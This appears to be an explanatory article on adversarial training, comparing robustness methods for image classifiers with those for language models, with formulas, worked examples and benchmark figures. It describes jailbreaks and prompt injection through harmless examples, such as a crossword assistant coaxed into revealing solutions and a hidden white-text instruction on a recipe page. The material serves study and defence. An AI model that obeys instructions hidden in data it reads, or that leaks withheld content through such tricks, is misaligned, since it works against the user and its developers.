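# Adversarial training for models that output text, compared with classifiers

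## Adversarial training, classifiers and models that write text

Adversarial training is a way of making a machine-learning model harder to fool. Developers search for inputs on which the model fails, train the model on them, and then search again, since the retrained model may fail somewhere new. The method comes from work on classifiers, which sort each input into one of a fixed list of categories, such as spam and not spam. Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, judged from a large body of experiments that no other method does more to make classifiers robust.

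Language models, the systems behind chatbots, write their answers rather than choosing from a fixed list of labels as classifiers do, so an answer can be any string of characters. Developers use adversarial training on these models too, mainly to stop people from getting them to produce content they are supposed to withhold. The method broadly carries over, but it relies on properties of a fixed label set that open-ended text lacks.

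### Classifiers and how they fail

A classifier takes an input *x*, such as a photograph stored as a list of pixel values, and returns one of *K* labels. It computes a number for each label and picks the label with the largest number. The numbers are nonnegative and add up to one, so a reader can treat the number for "cat" as the probability that "cat" is the right label. The numbers depend on the model's weights, the parameters that training sets, which papers usually write as *θ*.

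Training also needs a loss, which measures how wrong the model is on a given example. For classifiers, the loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct label. A model that gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 has a loss of about 0.1 on that example, and one that gives it 0.01 has a loss of about 4.6. Ordinary training changes the weights in many small steps to reduce the average loss over a large set of labelled examples.

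An adversarial example is an input chosen to make a model give a wrong or forbidden output. In the best-known version, an attacker changes the pixels of a photograph so slightly that a person sees no difference, but a classifier that labelled the original correctly mislabels the altered one. Such pictures almost never occur by chance, so a model can fail badly on them and still have a low average loss, and ordinary training does little to correct these failures.

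### Training on the worst case

Defending against every conceivable input is hopeless, because an attacker with no restrictions could simply swap the photograph of a cat for a photograph of a dog. The defender therefore has to state in advance which inputs the attacker may submit. These are the allowed inputs, also called the threat model. For images, a common choice is every picture in which no pixel differs from the original by more than some small amount. If *A(x)* stands for the set of allowed versions of *x*, then adversarial training aims at the following, which is the formula of Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, in slightly different notation:

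$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\ \max_{x'\in A(x)} L(\theta, x', y)\ \right]$$

The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. For an input *x* with correct label *y*, drawn from the data *D*, the "max" is the inner search for the allowed version *x′* with the highest loss *L*. The 𝔼 averages these worst-case losses over the data. The "min" stands for choosing weights that make this average as small as possible, and each step toward such weights is an outer update.

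Suppose a picture of a handwritten 7 has only three allowed versions, and the model gives the label "7" a probability of 0.9 on the original, 0.67 on a slightly darkened copy and 0.1 on a copy with a few altered pixels. The losses are roughly 0.1, 0.4 and 2.3. Ordinary training would use the original, where the loss is already low, and change the weights little. Adversarial training uses the copy with altered pixels, which has the highest loss, keeps the label "7", and adjusts the weights to reduce that loss. The darkened copy may then have the highest loss, so adversarial training has to search again each time the weights change instead of reusing a fixed set of hard examples.

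Training on the worst case is appealing because, in theory, it comes with a guarantee. If the loss is small on the worst allowed input, it is small on all the others, so no attack that stays within the allowed set can succeed. The guarantee doesn't cover inputs outside the set, and it holds only if the inner search finds the worst input. Real image classifiers have far more than three allowed versions of each picture, so developers rely on search procedures that find a bad input quickly but don't prove that no worse one exists. In this literature, an "attack" is usually a search procedure of this kind.

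### Models that write text

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are often whole words or parts of words. Given a prompt *x*, the model assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of being the first token of the answer. The software around the model picks one token according to these probabilities and adds it to the answer. The model then computes probabilities for the next token from the prompt and the prefix, which is the part of the answer already written. This repeats until the software picks a special token that ends the answer.

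The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities at each step. For an answer *y* made up of the tokens *y₁* to *y_T*:

$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = p_\theta(\text{end} \mid x, y)\ \prod_{t=1}^{T} p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here *y_{<t}* is the prefix before position *t*, and the factor in front of the product is the probability that the answer stops where it does. Vieira, LeBrun and colleagues (2024), in *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters*, note that modern language models are defined by a product of this form. Suppose a model is asked "How many legs does a spider have?" and gives "Eight" a probability of 0.6 as the first token, a full stop 0.5 as the second, and the end marker 0.9 after that. The answer "Eight." then has a probability of 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.9, or 0.27. Much of the remaining probability may belong to answers that are just as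 good, such as "Spiders have eight legs."

Each step of this process is a classification. The model assigns a probability to each label in a fixed list, its vocabulary. One could therefore think of a language model as a classifier that runs many times in a row. But people care about the finished answer, and a single token rarely shows whether that answer is correct or harmful. Each chosen token also affects all later choices, because it becomes part of the prefix.

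A small change to the input can greatly change a language model's output even when nobody is attacking it. Vieira and colleagues gave GPT-2, a language model from 2019, the opening of a proverb, "In the kingdom of the blind, the". The most likely continuation was the usual ending about the one-eyed man. When a single space was added to the end of the prompt, the probability that the next token, or piece of text, would be "one" fell from 0.98 to 0.0000005, and the model wrote about the ills of the world instead. GPT-2's vocabulary has a token for "one" that includes the space before it, and that token no longer fits when the prompt already contains the space.

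### How many answers there are

A digit classifier has ten possible outputs and a large image classifier may have a thousand. For a language model, take a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and consider only answers that are exactly 20 tokens long, about the length of one sentence. There are 50,000 options at each of the 20 positions, which makes

$$50{,}000^{20} \approx 10^{94}$$

possible answers. Counting characters leads to the same kind of number. A standard English keyboard offers 95 printable characters, including the space, and there are 95¹⁰⁰, or about 10¹⁹⁸, different strings of 100 characters. Without a limit on length the set is infinite, since any string can grow by one more character. Actual systems do cut answers off somewhere, but a limit of 1,000 tokens still leaves roughly 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ answers of that full length alone.

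Most of these strings are gibberish, so the count exaggerates the problem, but there are still too many sensible strings to check. If only ten tokens make sense at each position, twenty positions allow 10²⁰ answers, and a computer that checked a million of them every second would need about three million years.

Models that produce text add a huge space of possible outputs to the problem of adversarial training. Adversarial training has always had to cope with a huge space of inputs, even for image classifiers. A colour picture of just 32 by 32 pixels, with 256 brightness levels for each of three colours, can take about 10⁷³⁹⁸ forms.

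The number of token sequences also differs from the number of texts, because several token sequences can spell the same text. Even "the model outputs this exact sentence" therefore describes a set of token sequences. A tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, normally produces one standard sequence for a given text, but the vocabulary permits many others. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) points out that their number grows exponentially with the length of the text, and Vieira and colleagues counted 78 ways to write "Hello, world" in GPT-2's tokens. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025) explains that a language model of the usual design gives all of a text's possible token sequences some probability above zero. In practice, nearly all of the probability goes to the standard sequence, so this complication is minor compared with the number of different texts.

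### Refusals, jailbreaks and prompt injections

Adversarial training of language models has mostly been developed to address one kind of failure, in which the model produces something its developers trained it not to produce. The examples in research papers tend to involve weapons or fraud, but the failure has the same structure in harmless cases.

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce content that its developers trained it to refuse. For example, a newspaper might train its crossword assistant to give hints but never solutions. If a reader asks for the answer to 7 across, the assistant refuses by replying that it can only offer a hint. If another reader asks for a short story in which a teacher reads the completed crossword aloud to her class, and the assistant writes it with the solutions included, that request is a jailbreak. Some jailbreaks are ordinary requests followed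 by an unreadable string of characters that a search program has found.

In a jailbreak the user is the attacker, whereas in a prompt injection someone else hides an instruction in data the model reads, and the model follows it instead of the user's instruction. For example, a user might ask an assistant to summarise a web page with a pancake recipe, and the page might contain white text on a white background telling any AI system to write a poem about the sea. If the assistant writes the poem, the injection has worked. The same poem would have been a good answer if the user had asked for it, so whether an output counts as a failure can depend on who requested it.

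The standard way to measure such attacks is the attack success rate, the share of test cases in which an attack obtains an answer judged a failure. Someone or something has to do the judging, either a person or another model, and researchers call this the judge. If *J* equals 1 for an answer that the judge counts as a failure and 0 for any other answer, then over *n* test cases

$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J(y_i)$$

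where *y_i* is the model's answer in case *i*. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give a deliberately silly criterion that works well as an illustration: an answer is a failure if it contains the word "hibiscus". If an attacker sends a gardening assistant 50 different prompts and 12 of the answers contain the word, the attack success rate is 24%. The number is perfectly precise, and it says nothing about safety, because the criterion does not. Chouldechova and colleagues also warn that the term means different things in different studies. Some allow the attacker a single try for each test case, and others allow many and count the best. An attack with a 5% chance on each independent try would score 5% under the single-try rule and about 64% if the attacker had 20 tries and needed only one success.

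### The same formula with text as the output

With these terms in place, the min-max formula has a version for language models. Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2026), in *Adversarial Self-Distillation*, write it, in essence, as

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\left[\ \max_{x'\in A(x)}\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid x')}\big[h(x,y)\big]\ \right]$$

The data *D* now consists of harmful requests. The allowed inputs *A(x)* are the prompts that an attacker can construct from the request *x* without changing its intent, for example by rephrasing it or adding characters at the end. The function *h* equals 1 if the answer *y* complies with the original request and 0 otherwise. Since the model may give different answers to the same prompt, the innermost part of the formula averages *h* over the possible answers, which gives the probability that the model complies. The inner search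 looks for the prompt that makes this probability highest, and the outer update changes the weights to lower it.

The two formulas look similar, but the language model's formula has no correct label *y*. Instead, it has a function that must evaluate any text and an average over every answer the model could write. For answers of 20 tokens, that average has about 10⁹⁴ terms, so nobody computes it exactly and training has to use substitutes. The aims also differ. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) describes the classifier's task as keeping the same label when the input changes a little, and the language model's task as avoiding harmful output whatever the prompt. A classifier's training data contain the right answer for every attacked input, whereas "avoid harmful output" rules out some answers without specifying which of the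 countless others the model should give.

This comparison raises three questions. First, what does a fixed set of labels contribute to adversarial training, and what happens to each contribution when the output is free text? Second, how do researchers build sets of adversarial examples for models that write text, when they must decide which inputs to search for, which answers count as failures and what the model should have written instead? Third, how much of the range of possible failures can such sets represent (their coverage), when nobody can list all the possible failures?

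## Why a fixed set of labels makes adversarial training work

With a fixed set of labels, developers know the right answer to every training example, and that answer stays right when an attacker changes the input slightly. They can list all the wrong answers. They have a loss function that changes smoothly and closely tracks the mistakes they want to prevent, and they can count those mistakes without a person or another model judging each output. Adversarial training of classifiers depends on all four properties, and even with them it has only partly succeeded.

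### What the labels provide

A photograph that someone labelled "cat" before training still shows a cat if every pixel becomes slightly darker. Developers can therefore give the original label to an altered picture that the inner search has just produced, without anyone looking at it. This works only while the changes are small. Mądry and colleagues point out that an attacker who is allowed to change each pixel by more than half the brightness range can turn any picture into a uniform grey square, for which no label is right.

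A classifier with ten labels can be wrong about a given picture in only nine ways, so attackers and defenders can go through all of them.

The loss is useful because its slope with respect to each pixel shows whether to increase or decrease that pixel to raise the loss. A classifier computes a score for each label, then turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. A small change in a pixel produces a small change in the probabilities, and therefore in the loss, so the slope can be calculated. The set of slopes for all the pixels is called the gradient.

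The size of the loss can also show whether the classifier is right. A loss below ln 2, or about 0.69, rules out a mistake because the correct label has a probability above one half. With *K* labels, a loss above ln *K* guarantees a mistake, because the correct label has less than an equal share of the probability and some other label must have more. Between these two values, the classifier may be right or wrong. The upper value is 1.10 for three labels, 2.30 for ten and 6.91 for a thousand. The smooth slope also depends partly on the input, since a pixel can become slightly darker. Classifiers that read text lose that advantage because a word can't change slightly.

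Counting a classifier's mistakes takes one comparison per picture, between the label it gives and the label on file. The usual measure is robust accuracy, the share of test pictures that the classifier still labels correctly after an attack. Because the count is mechanical, outsiders can repeat it, and their checks have exposed defences that did not work. An early version of the main public ranking, RobustBench's *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*, includes three published defences with a robust accuracy below 0.3%, compared with 0% for a classifier with no defence.

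### A classifier with three labels

For a very simple classifier, the list of wrong answers settles completely whether an attack can succeed. Suppose a picture has only two pixels, with brightness between 0 and 1, and the classifier chooses between "cat", "dog" and "horse". It is linear, which means that it multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds the results to get a score:

- The weights for "cat" are (2, 1).
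- The weights for "dog" are (1, 1).
- The weights for "horse" are (−1, 3).

The picture *x* = (0.3, 0.1) shows a cat. The classifier scores it 0.7 for "cat", 0.4 for "dog" and 0 for "horse", so it labels the picture correctly. An attacker may change each pixel by at most *ε*.

To make "horse" win, the attacker has to erase the lead of "cat" over "horse", which is 0.7. The difference between the two sets of weights is (3, −2). Darkening the first pixel by *ε* reduces the lead by 3*ε*, and brightening the second by *ε* reduces it by another 2*ε*. No allowed change does more damage, so the most the attacker can take away is 5*ε*. The same reasoning works for any linear classifier. If *w_j* stands for the weights of label *j*, the correct label *y* is safe exactly when

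$$(w_y - w_j)\cdot x \;>\; \varepsilon \sum_i \left|w_{y,i} - w_{j,i}\right| \qquad \text{for every other label } j$$

The left side is the lead of the correct label, and the right side is the largest amount by which the attacker can reduce it. The example needs two checks:

| Rival label | Lead of "cat" | Largest loss of lead at *ε* = 0.1 | Largest loss of lead at *ε* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
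| horse | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

At *ε* = 0.1, "cat" keeps its lead over both "dog" and "horse", which proves that no allowed picture fools the classifier. At *ε* = 0.2, "cat" can lose its lead over "horse". The attacker submits (0.1, 0.3), and the scores are 0.5 for "cat", 0.4 for "dog" and 0.8 for "horse".

"Dog" had the second-highest score on the original picture, but the successful attack makes the classifier choose "horse", which had the lowest. Someone who checked only "dog" would have wrongly declared the picture safe at *ε* = 0.2. Checking every wrong label prevents this error and takes only *K* − 1 checks for *K* labels. That is 999 checks for a thousand labels, and one for a filter that either allows or blocks a chatbot's answer.

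### Attacks and certificates for neural networks

A neural network's scores are not simple weighted sums, so no short formula gives the smallest lead that an attacker can force. Researchers can still test each wrong label in turn. In a targeted attack, they pick one wrong label and search for an allowed picture that gives it a higher score than the correct label. For a classifier with ten labels, nine such searches cover every possible mistake.

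AutoAttack, the standard test suite for image classifiers, consists of four attacks, two of which are targeted, according to *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026). One of those two replaces the usual loss with a measure based on the difference between scores. This avoids the range of values where the usual loss doesn't determine whether the classifier is wrong. Robey reports that the BETA attack, which searches for each wrong label separately and keeps the best result, matched AutoAttack's estimates of robustness.

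A certificate proves that a classifier is safe within stated limits, which a failed attack cannot do. One way to get a certificate for a large network is randomized smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter developed in 2019. The method makes many copies of a picture, adds random noise to each, runs the classifier on all of them and returns the most common label. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites it as an example of a certified defence.

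A small change to the original picture can shift only a limited share of the votes, because the noisy copies of two similar pictures look much alike. Suppose the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation *σ*, the winning label gets at least a share *p_A* of the votes in the long run, and every other label gets at most *p_B*. Then no change smaller than

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

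can alter the outcome of the vote. Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, and the size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixels. With *σ* = 0.5, *p_A* = 0.9 and *p_B* = 0.1, the safe distance is about 0.64. Since the shares come from a finite sample of noisy copies, the certificate holds with high confidence rather than certainty, and it applies to the vote, not to a single run of the network.

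The vote depends on a short list of labels. A classifier can label nine out of ten noisy copies "cat" because it has few labels to choose from. If every copy could receive a different answer, the vote might have no winner to certify.

### Projected gradient descent

Certificates are slow to compute and usually cover only small changes, so most adversarial training relies on attacks for its inner search. The usual choice is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which Mądry and colleagues used in the experiments that established the method. Despite its name, PGD climbs toward a higher loss here. It works as follows:

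1. Start from a random picture within the allowed set, by adding noise of at most *ε* to each pixel.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels.
3. Move every pixel by a fixed step *α*, up or down, whichever raises the loss.
4. If a pixel is now more than *ε* away from its original value, move it back to the nearest allowed value. This is the "projection".
5. Repeat the last three steps a set number of times.

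In symbols, with *Π* for the projection:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)\right)$$

This example runs PGD on the two-pixel cat with *ε* = 0.2 and *α* = 0.1, starting from the original picture to keep the numbers simple. The loss there is 0.81. The gradient points toward a darker first pixel and a brighter second one, so PGD moves to (0.2, 0.2), where the loss is 0.97, and then to (0.1, 0.3), where the loss is 1.18 and the classifier labels the picture "horse". A third step would lead to (0, 0.4), which is outside the allowed set, so the projection returns the picture to (0.1, 0.3). The outer update then trains the classifier on this picture with the label "cat".

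PGD could stop at a point where every small step lowers the loss, even though a picture with a much higher loss exists elsewhere in the allowed set. Mądry and colleagues checked for this by running PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test pictures. The runs ended at many different pictures, but the final losses were close together, without outliers. This makes it plausible that PGD usually finds something near the worst case, though there could still be rare pictures with a much higher loss that following the gradient doesn't reach.

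The outer update treats the attacked picture as an ordinary training example, although the worst picture changes when the weights change. Danskin's theorem shows that this update still lowers the worst-case loss under certain conditions. Real networks don't quite meet those conditions, but the loss on attacked pictures fell steadily in the experiments.

When Mądry and colleagues trained networks using a weaker search, a single large gradient step, the networks learned to handle only the pictures that step produced and had no robustness against PGD. Some small networks trained against PGD also failed, giving the same label to every picture.

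### How robust the best classifiers are

Researchers mostly measure progress on two collections of photographs. CIFAR-10 has tiny ones in ten categories, such as frogs and trucks, and ImageNet has larger ones in a thousand categories. Each pixel's brightness runs from 0 to 255, and the attacker can usually change it by at most 8 for CIFAR-10 (written 8/255) and 4 for ImageNet.

Mądry and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 network on pictures altered by seven steps of PGD. It labelled 87.3% of unaltered pictures correctly, 56.1% after a one-step attack and 45.8% after 20 steps of PGD. When RobustBench later tested a version of this network with AutoAttack, it labelled 44.04% correctly. An ordinary network in the same ranking labelled 94.78% of unaltered pictures correctly but 0% under attack, so adversarial training had helped, though the network still mislabelled more than half of the pictures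 under AutoAttack.

Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, analysed 186 models from RobustBench, the newest from 2024. The most robust model for each dataset comes from MeanSparse. Larger experiments on ImageNet have surpassed these results. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, trained a network with a billion parameters on more than a billion images. They limited the computation by starting with shrunken images and two-step attacks, then switching to full-size images and three-step attacks near the end. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data*, report 71.54% accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack.

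| Model | Pictures and limit per pixel | Accuracy, unaltered | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, as tested by RobustBench | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| RobustBench leader in Bunzel | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% |
| RobustBench leader in Bunzel | ImageNet, 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% |
| Wang and colleagues | ImageNet, 4/255 | 83.9% | 71.0% |

Wang and colleagues used a billion pictures, most of which came from the web with captions instead of labels. They trained the network to match each picture to its own caption rather than to the other captions in the same batch. So even without a fixed set of labels, each training step had a known right answer and a finite list of wrong ones.

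### Where the method falls short

On CIFAR-10, the best robust accuracy is still about 18 percentage points below the same model's accuracy on unaltered pictures. Bunzel compared adversarially trained models with ordinary models of identical design, where published figures allowed it, and found that the robust ones were less accurate on unaltered pictures, by an average of 7.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 points on ImageNet.

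People seem to label attacked pictures more accurately than classifiers do, but they also make mistakes. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained a CIFAR-10 model with a robust accuracy of 73.71% and showed three members of their team the 2,629 attacked pictures that it got wrong. Assuming people would label all the remaining pictures correctly, their average accuracy on the full test set would be 90.46%. The attack targeted the network, so this figure overstates how well people would withstand an attack aimed at them.

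Bartoldson and colleagues classed 727 of the 2,629 misclassified pictures as invalid, meaning that they no longer clearly showed the object named by their label. For 39% of these, the network and most of the people chose the same wrong label. So even at 8/255, the assumption that an attack leaves the correct label unchanged fails for about 7% of the test set. Without the invalid pictures, the model's score rises to 79.49% and the estimate for people to 96.46%, which is still a large gap.

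More computing power alone is unlikely to close the gap between networks and people. Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of many sizes on different amounts of data and fitted curves to the results. The curves level off near 90% robust accuracy, and matching people would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips available at the time.

Robust classifiers also need far more data than ordinary ones. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018), Schmidt and colleagues gave a theoretical reason, using a simple problem with two classes in which each input is a list of *d* numbers scattered around one of two centres. In some versions, a single example is enough to learn an accurate classifier, but a robust one needs a number of examples that grows roughly with √*d*. For a CIFAR-10 picture, which consists of 3,072 numbers,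 √*d* is about 55. Real photographs are not scattered around two centres, so this figure only illustrates how the gap can grow with the size of the input. Hu and colleagues cite this result as one reason adversarial training of language models generalises poorly.

Later work on image classifiers fits the theory. In the early copy of RobustBench, two entries use the same network design, but the one trained with extra data has a robust accuracy of 65.87%, compared with 57.14% for the other. Developers then turned to artificial pictures from image generators. Bartoldson and colleagues used 300 million of them, whereas CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training pictures of its own. However, Pan, Tang and colleagues raise the possibility in *Rethinking RobustBench* that artificial training pictures resemble the test pictures closely enough to inflate the scores.

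Robustness is strongest against the kind of change used in training. Mądry and colleagues trained a network to recognise handwritten digits when each pixel could change by up to 0.3 of the brightness range, and its accuracy dropped sharply just beyond that limit. Accuracy can also drop when the limit is measured differently. Wang and colleagues trained a network only against small changes to each pixel, then tested it with a limit on the total change across the picture instead. With the square root of the summed squared changes limited to 2, accuracy was 70.4%, almost as high as under the per-pixel limit used in training. With the plain sum of the changes limited to 75, which lets the attacker alter a few pixels drastically, accuracy was 46.7%. That was still about 13 points higher than earlier models trained the same way, so some of the protection carries over.

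### Whether more labels make it harder

If a short list of wrong answers helps, adding labels should make attacks easier. In a linear classifier, adding a label without changing the other weights gives an attacker one more wrong answer to aim for and removes none, so a picture can become easier to attack but never harder. This argument doesn't apply when developers retrain a network with the longer list, because all the weights change.

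CIFAR-100 is a companion to CIFAR-10 with a hundred categories instead of ten. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports results for the same network design and ten-step PGD training on both. In the mildest setting, robust accuracy was 46.95% on CIFAR-10 and 23.78% on CIFAR-100. The number of labels may not explain the whole gap, because CIFAR-100 also has only a tenth as many training pictures per label and its categories are harder to tell apart. Accuracy is lower on CIFAR-100 even without an attack. Bunzel lists an ordinary network design with 96.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 80.75% on CIFAR-100.

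The top RobustBench model for ImageNet chooses among a thousand labels and keeps 79% of its ordinary accuracy under attack, about the same as the top CIFAR-10 model. The top CIFAR-100 model keeps only 60%, falling from 75.13% on unaltered pictures to 44.78% under attack. But the ImageNet attacker may change each pixel only half as much as the CIFAR attackers, and ImageNet has more and larger pictures. None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the number of labels. Isolating it would require training the same network twice on the same pictures, once with the full list of labels and once after merging similar ones, and measuring the second network's mistakes against the merged list.

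## Defining a wrong answer when many answers are right

A language model asked how many legs a spider has can correctly reply "Eight." or "Spiders have eight legs." Without a single right label to compare with, developers need a rule that separates failures from acceptable answers. The rule also determines which inputs an attacker may use and how anyone can check the result.

### Three rules for what counts as a failure

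A consistency rule says that the answer should match the one the model gives when nobody has tampered with the input. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, define robustness in this way, as the largest change in the output that an allowed change to the input can cause. If *f(x)* is the model's answer to *x*, and *d* measures the distance between two answers, the attacker looks for

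$$\max_{x'\in A(x)} d\big(f(x), f(x')\big)$$

and succeeds if the distance exceeds some limit. For a classifier, *d* is 0 when the labels agree and 1 when they differ. Text has no such simple measure. "The shop is closed" and "The shop is open" differ by one word, while "The shop is closed" and "They have shut for today" have no words in common but mean nearly the same thing.

A consistency rule suits translation, since a typo in a French sentence shouldn't change the English one. It also suits prompt injection, because a summary of a pancake recipe should stay the same when someone hides an instruction in the web page to write a poem. However, if the model mistranslates the clean sentence and repeats the mistake on the altered one, the distance between the two outputs is zero and the error isn't counted as a failure.

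A forbidden-set rule lists or describes answers that the model must never give. Hu and colleagues use a version of the function *h* that depends only on the answer, with *h(y)* = 1 for harmful text. The attacker then looks for the prompt that gives the forbidden answers the highest total probability:

$$\max_{x'}\ \Pr_{y\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid x')}\big[h(y)=1\big] \;=\; \max_{x'} \sum_{y:\,h(y)=1} p_\theta(y\mid x')$$

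For the newspaper's crossword assistant, *h* equals 1 for any answer that reveals a solution, whether the assistant states it plainly, puts it in a story or spells it backwards. This rule fits jailbreaks, but a model can satisfy it perfectly by replying "No" to everything, which is an extreme case of over-refusal.

A correctness rule accepts every answer that does the task. If *C(x)* is the set of correct answers to *x*, the attacker looks for

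$$\max_{x'\in A(x)}\ \Pr_{y\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid x')}\big[y\notin C(x)\big]$$

Suppose an attacker adds a sentence about ants to the spider question. Every sentence that gives the number as eight is still correct, and "Six." is still wrong. For some tasks, a program can check whether an answer belongs to *C(x)*, for instance by comparing a final number or running code on test cases. But nobody can list all the good translations of a paragraph, so researchers usually compare a translation with one or two that people have written. A classifier is the special case in which *C(x)* contains a single label.

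### Which inputs the attacker may use

Consistency and correctness only make sense if the attacker's changes don't change the right answer. If an attacker replaces "The cat is asleep" with "The dog is awake", the translation should change. Rando and colleagues attribute the usual limits on image changes to the same requirement.

With a forbidden set, there is no such reason to limit the input. The crossword solution is forbidden whether the prompt is a polite request, a ten-page story or a string of random characters. Even when *h* also depends on the original request, the attacker's wording doesn't change what is forbidden. The allowed inputs therefore grow from a small neighbourhood around each example to nearly every text the model can read. The few exceptions include requests to repeat a harmful passage, which Rando and colleagues note produce harmful output without revealing a meaningful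 new weakness. They add that researchers have no common standard for excluding such prompts.

Prompt injection falls between these cases. Consistency requires the attacker to leave the user's request and the web page's genuine contents unchanged, so there is a clean answer to compare with. But consistency doesn't limit what text the attacker can add.

Researchers can check a robustness test for an image classifier by letting the attacker change the image without restriction. The attack should then always succeed, so a failure suggests that the test is faulty. Schwinn and colleagues point out that this check doesn't carry over to language models, where attackers can already change the input without limit and automated attacks still often fail.

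Rando and colleagues give two reasons why a forbidden set may not make the defender's job easier, even though a language model only has to avoid certain content in every context, while an image classifier has to recognise guacamole as guacamole and never mistake a cat for it. The same content can take many forms, and an attacker can split a harmful request into harmless-looking questions. For example, a reader could ask the crossword assistant for the first letter of 7 across, then the second, and so on. Each reply might pass as a hint, but together they give the solution, so checking one answer at a time misses the failure.

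### Seq2Sick and the size of the target

Before today's chatbots existed, *Seq2Sick* (Cheng, Yi and colleagues, 2018) attacked models that summarised news or translated English into German. These were sequence-to-sequence models, which read one text and write another.

Seq2Sick's non-overlapping attack tries to change the output word at every position, while its keyword attack tries to make chosen words appear anywhere in the output. The paper gives an example of the harm one word can do. In a German sentence about a policeman who helps protesters, replacing "hilft" (helps) with "verhaftet" (arrests) means that he arrests them.

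The keyword attack needs a loss that works without a correct label. At each position *t* of the output, the model gives every word *w* a score *z_t(w)*. For a keyword *k*, the attack minimises

$$\min_{t}\Big[\max_{w\neq k} z_t(w) - z_t(k)\Big]$$

apart from a cap that stops it once the keyword leads by a set margin. The bracket measures how far the keyword trails the best other word at position *t*. If it trails by 4 points at the first position, 1.5 at the second and 3 at the third, the loss is 1.5, and the attack concentrates on the second position. With several keywords, the attack adds up their losses and keeps them from competing for the same position.

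| Attack on the translation model | Success rate | Average number of input words changed |
|---|---|---|
| Non-overlapping | 89.4% | 3.5 |
| One keyword | 100.0% | 1.8 |
| Two keywords | 91.0% | 4.0 |
| Three keywords | 69.6% | 5.3 |

On summaries, the non-overlapping attack succeeded in 84% to 86% of cases, and the three-keyword attack in 37% to 43%.

Some of these successes are less impressive than they look. The translation inputs averaged 11.5 words, so the three-keyword attack rewrote nearly half of each sentence. A harmless shift in word positions also counts as a success for the non-overlapping attack, because "Now two men jump" differs from "Two men jump" at every position. In one of the published examples, the German word for "water" appears in both translations, one position apart.

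Cheng and colleagues concluded that sequence-to-sequence models are inherently more robust than image classifiers. They argued that an attacker can rarely force the model to write one particular sentence, and that people notice a changed word more easily than a slightly changed pixel. The second argument matters little for jailbreaks, because the attacker is the user and doesn't need to hide the change from anyone.

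Forcing a model to output one exact sentence is hard, but an attacker rarely needs to. Suppose a prompt gives each of ten million forbidden answers a probability of one in a billion. Any particular one is very unlikely to appear, even in 500 tries. But together they have a probability of 1%, so 500 independent tries produce at least one forbidden answer about 99% of the time. The results in *Seq2Sick* are consistent with this. Its attack always succeeded when the output had to contain one given keyword, but only about 70% of the time when it had to contain three, which far fewer sentences do.

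A large output space can help the attacker when many outputs count as failures, though it also makes the search harder. Schwinn and colleagues observe that automated attacks usually fall well short of 100% success on undefended language models, whereas they generally break undefended image classifiers completely. But people find jailbreaks that the automated attacks miss, so the shortfall is poor evidence that the models are robust.

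### Changes that keep the meaning

*Seq2Sick* limited the number of changed words and favoured replacements that the model represents similarly to the original words. This doesn't ensure that a sentence keeps its meaning. In one example, "wearing swim trunks jump" became "wearing dog Leon comes". Cheng and colleagues found that only 2.2% of a sample of altered texts changed in sentiment, but a sentence can keep its sentiment and describe something else.

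Michel, Li and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, proposed that an attack should count only if it preserves the meaning of the input and destroys the meaning of the output. They measure both with scores between 0 and 1. Let *s_in* be the similarity between the original and altered inputs. Let *q* be the similarity between the model's translation of the original and a human translation, and *q′* the same for the altered input. The attack's success is

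$$S = s_{\text{in}} + \frac{q-q'}{q}$$

with the fraction set to zero if the translation didn't get worse. A value above 1 means that the attack damaged the output more than the input.

For example, one attack introduced typos such as "dierctement" into three words of the French sentence "Ils le réinvestissent directement en engageant plus de procès" (they reinvest it directly by starting more lawsuits). The model translated the original, rather badly, as "They direct it directly by engaging more cases." After the attack, it wrote only "de plus." The original and altered sentences had a similarity of 0.81 and the translation lost 84% of its score, so *S* is about 1.65. Typos in a sentence about July 1969 reduced the input similarity to 0.54 without lowering the translation's score, so that attack failed with *S* = 0.54.

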